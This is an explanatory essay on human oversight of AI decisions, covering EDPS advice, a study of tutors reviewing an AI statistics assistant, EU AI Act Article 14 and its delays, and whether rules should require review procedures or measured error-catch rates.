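The EDPS distinguishes two ways of using a second person. The second person can confirm or challenge the first person's decision, or both can decide without knowing what the other thinks. Deciding separately guards against the primed checks common among the Sydney nurses, but it guards less well against the AI's influence if both people have read its answer. One person could instead work from the original materials while the other reviews the AI's output, and a third could settle disagreements. This would take at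 least 12 minutes per output, so it suits only outputs where an error would be very serious.

Colleagues may also share the same pressures, so a second employee of the same company may approve an unfair decision for the same reason as the first. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

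### Three months of checking an AI tutor

All of these plans depend on people who will do the work well for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for a statistics course. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students over three months. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

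The tutors found the workload manageable but repetitive, and one said that it "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor". They rarely knew whether their comments had changed anything. They also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant should do, and one tutor noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations.

In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface:

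- a filter for choosing conversations
- a way to save conversations for later
- a page for discussing conversations with other tutors
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments
- a way to message students

They also revised the assistant's instructions once, in line with the tutors' comments, so that it would give shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

The tutors liked the filter and the discussion page best. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group. Faas and colleagues studied what the work was like and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

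The filter was popular with tutors, but it could conflict with using their hours well. They used it to find the most stimulating conversations, which may not be the riskiest, and an employer can't estimate how often the assistant goes wrong overall from conversations tutors chose themselves. The employer could assign most of the cases and let tutors choose the rest. Planting errors and giving feedback on whether tutors caught them might suit these tutors, who wanted to know how they were doing, but it would also add more repetitive reading.

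Faas and colleagues identify another conflict. Some tutors found the job more rewarding because they enjoyed learning from how the assistant answered. But overseers who learn from the system they oversee may come to share its judgments, making them less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### What European rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require overseers to form their own answer before seeing the system's, spend a minimum time on each case or catch any particular share of errors.

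Its most specific requirement covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't specify whether they may see the system's match before making their own comparison, so two quick reviews might satisfy it. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate.

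The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

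The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. The duty falls mainly on the companies that provide AI systems, but the bias also depends on the setting in which people use them. A software company can warn radiologists about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read in an hour. A warning may help no more than telling people to be objective did in the death penalty experiment.

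The EDPS paper gives more practical advice than the article, though it doesn't interpret the law. It calls for enough time to review each decision, training that includes examples of the system failing, and regular external audits of whether overseers rely on the system too much.

### A required procedure or a required catch rate

People can follow a procedure without achieving its purpose. The EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically generated debt notices for welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. An inspector who checked only whether a person had handled each notice might have found nothing wrong.

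In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose measuring how often overseers detect wrong outputs and how often they override them. Both are worth measuring because overseers who detect errors in a test may not be free to correct them at work. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change its decisions, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

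A rule based on catch rates would also need a limit on false alarms and enough test cases. An overseer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. Catching 140 of 200 gives the same rate but narrows the interval to 63% to 76%. Regulators could copy a rule from Chatrath and colleagues, who approve a review plan only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy meets the target. Their method also calculates the worst reviewer performance at which a plan would still qualify, so an auditor would have a specific number to check.

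Employers might respond by training people to recognise the test items, or by planting easy errors. An outside body could supply the errors and keep them secret, but the errors would have to resemble the employer's real cases. A small clinic would also struggle to collect 200 results for each overseer, though several clinics using the same software could pool their results.

Catch rates seem the better requirement when someone can establish the right answer and there are enough cases to measure. Measuring them reliably still requires procedures, such as hiding from overseers which outputs are tests. Procedures may be the only option for rare emergencies, or when nobody has decided what counts as an error. The course staff hadn't settled how much help the assistant should give in statistics, so a catch rate for the tutors would have measured how closely they agreed with whoever wrote the test.

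Even where errors are clear, someone has to decide how many of them overseers may miss. Langer and colleagues point out that setting any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a value judgment. People harmed by missed errors may want a higher catch rate than those who pay for the reviewers' time.
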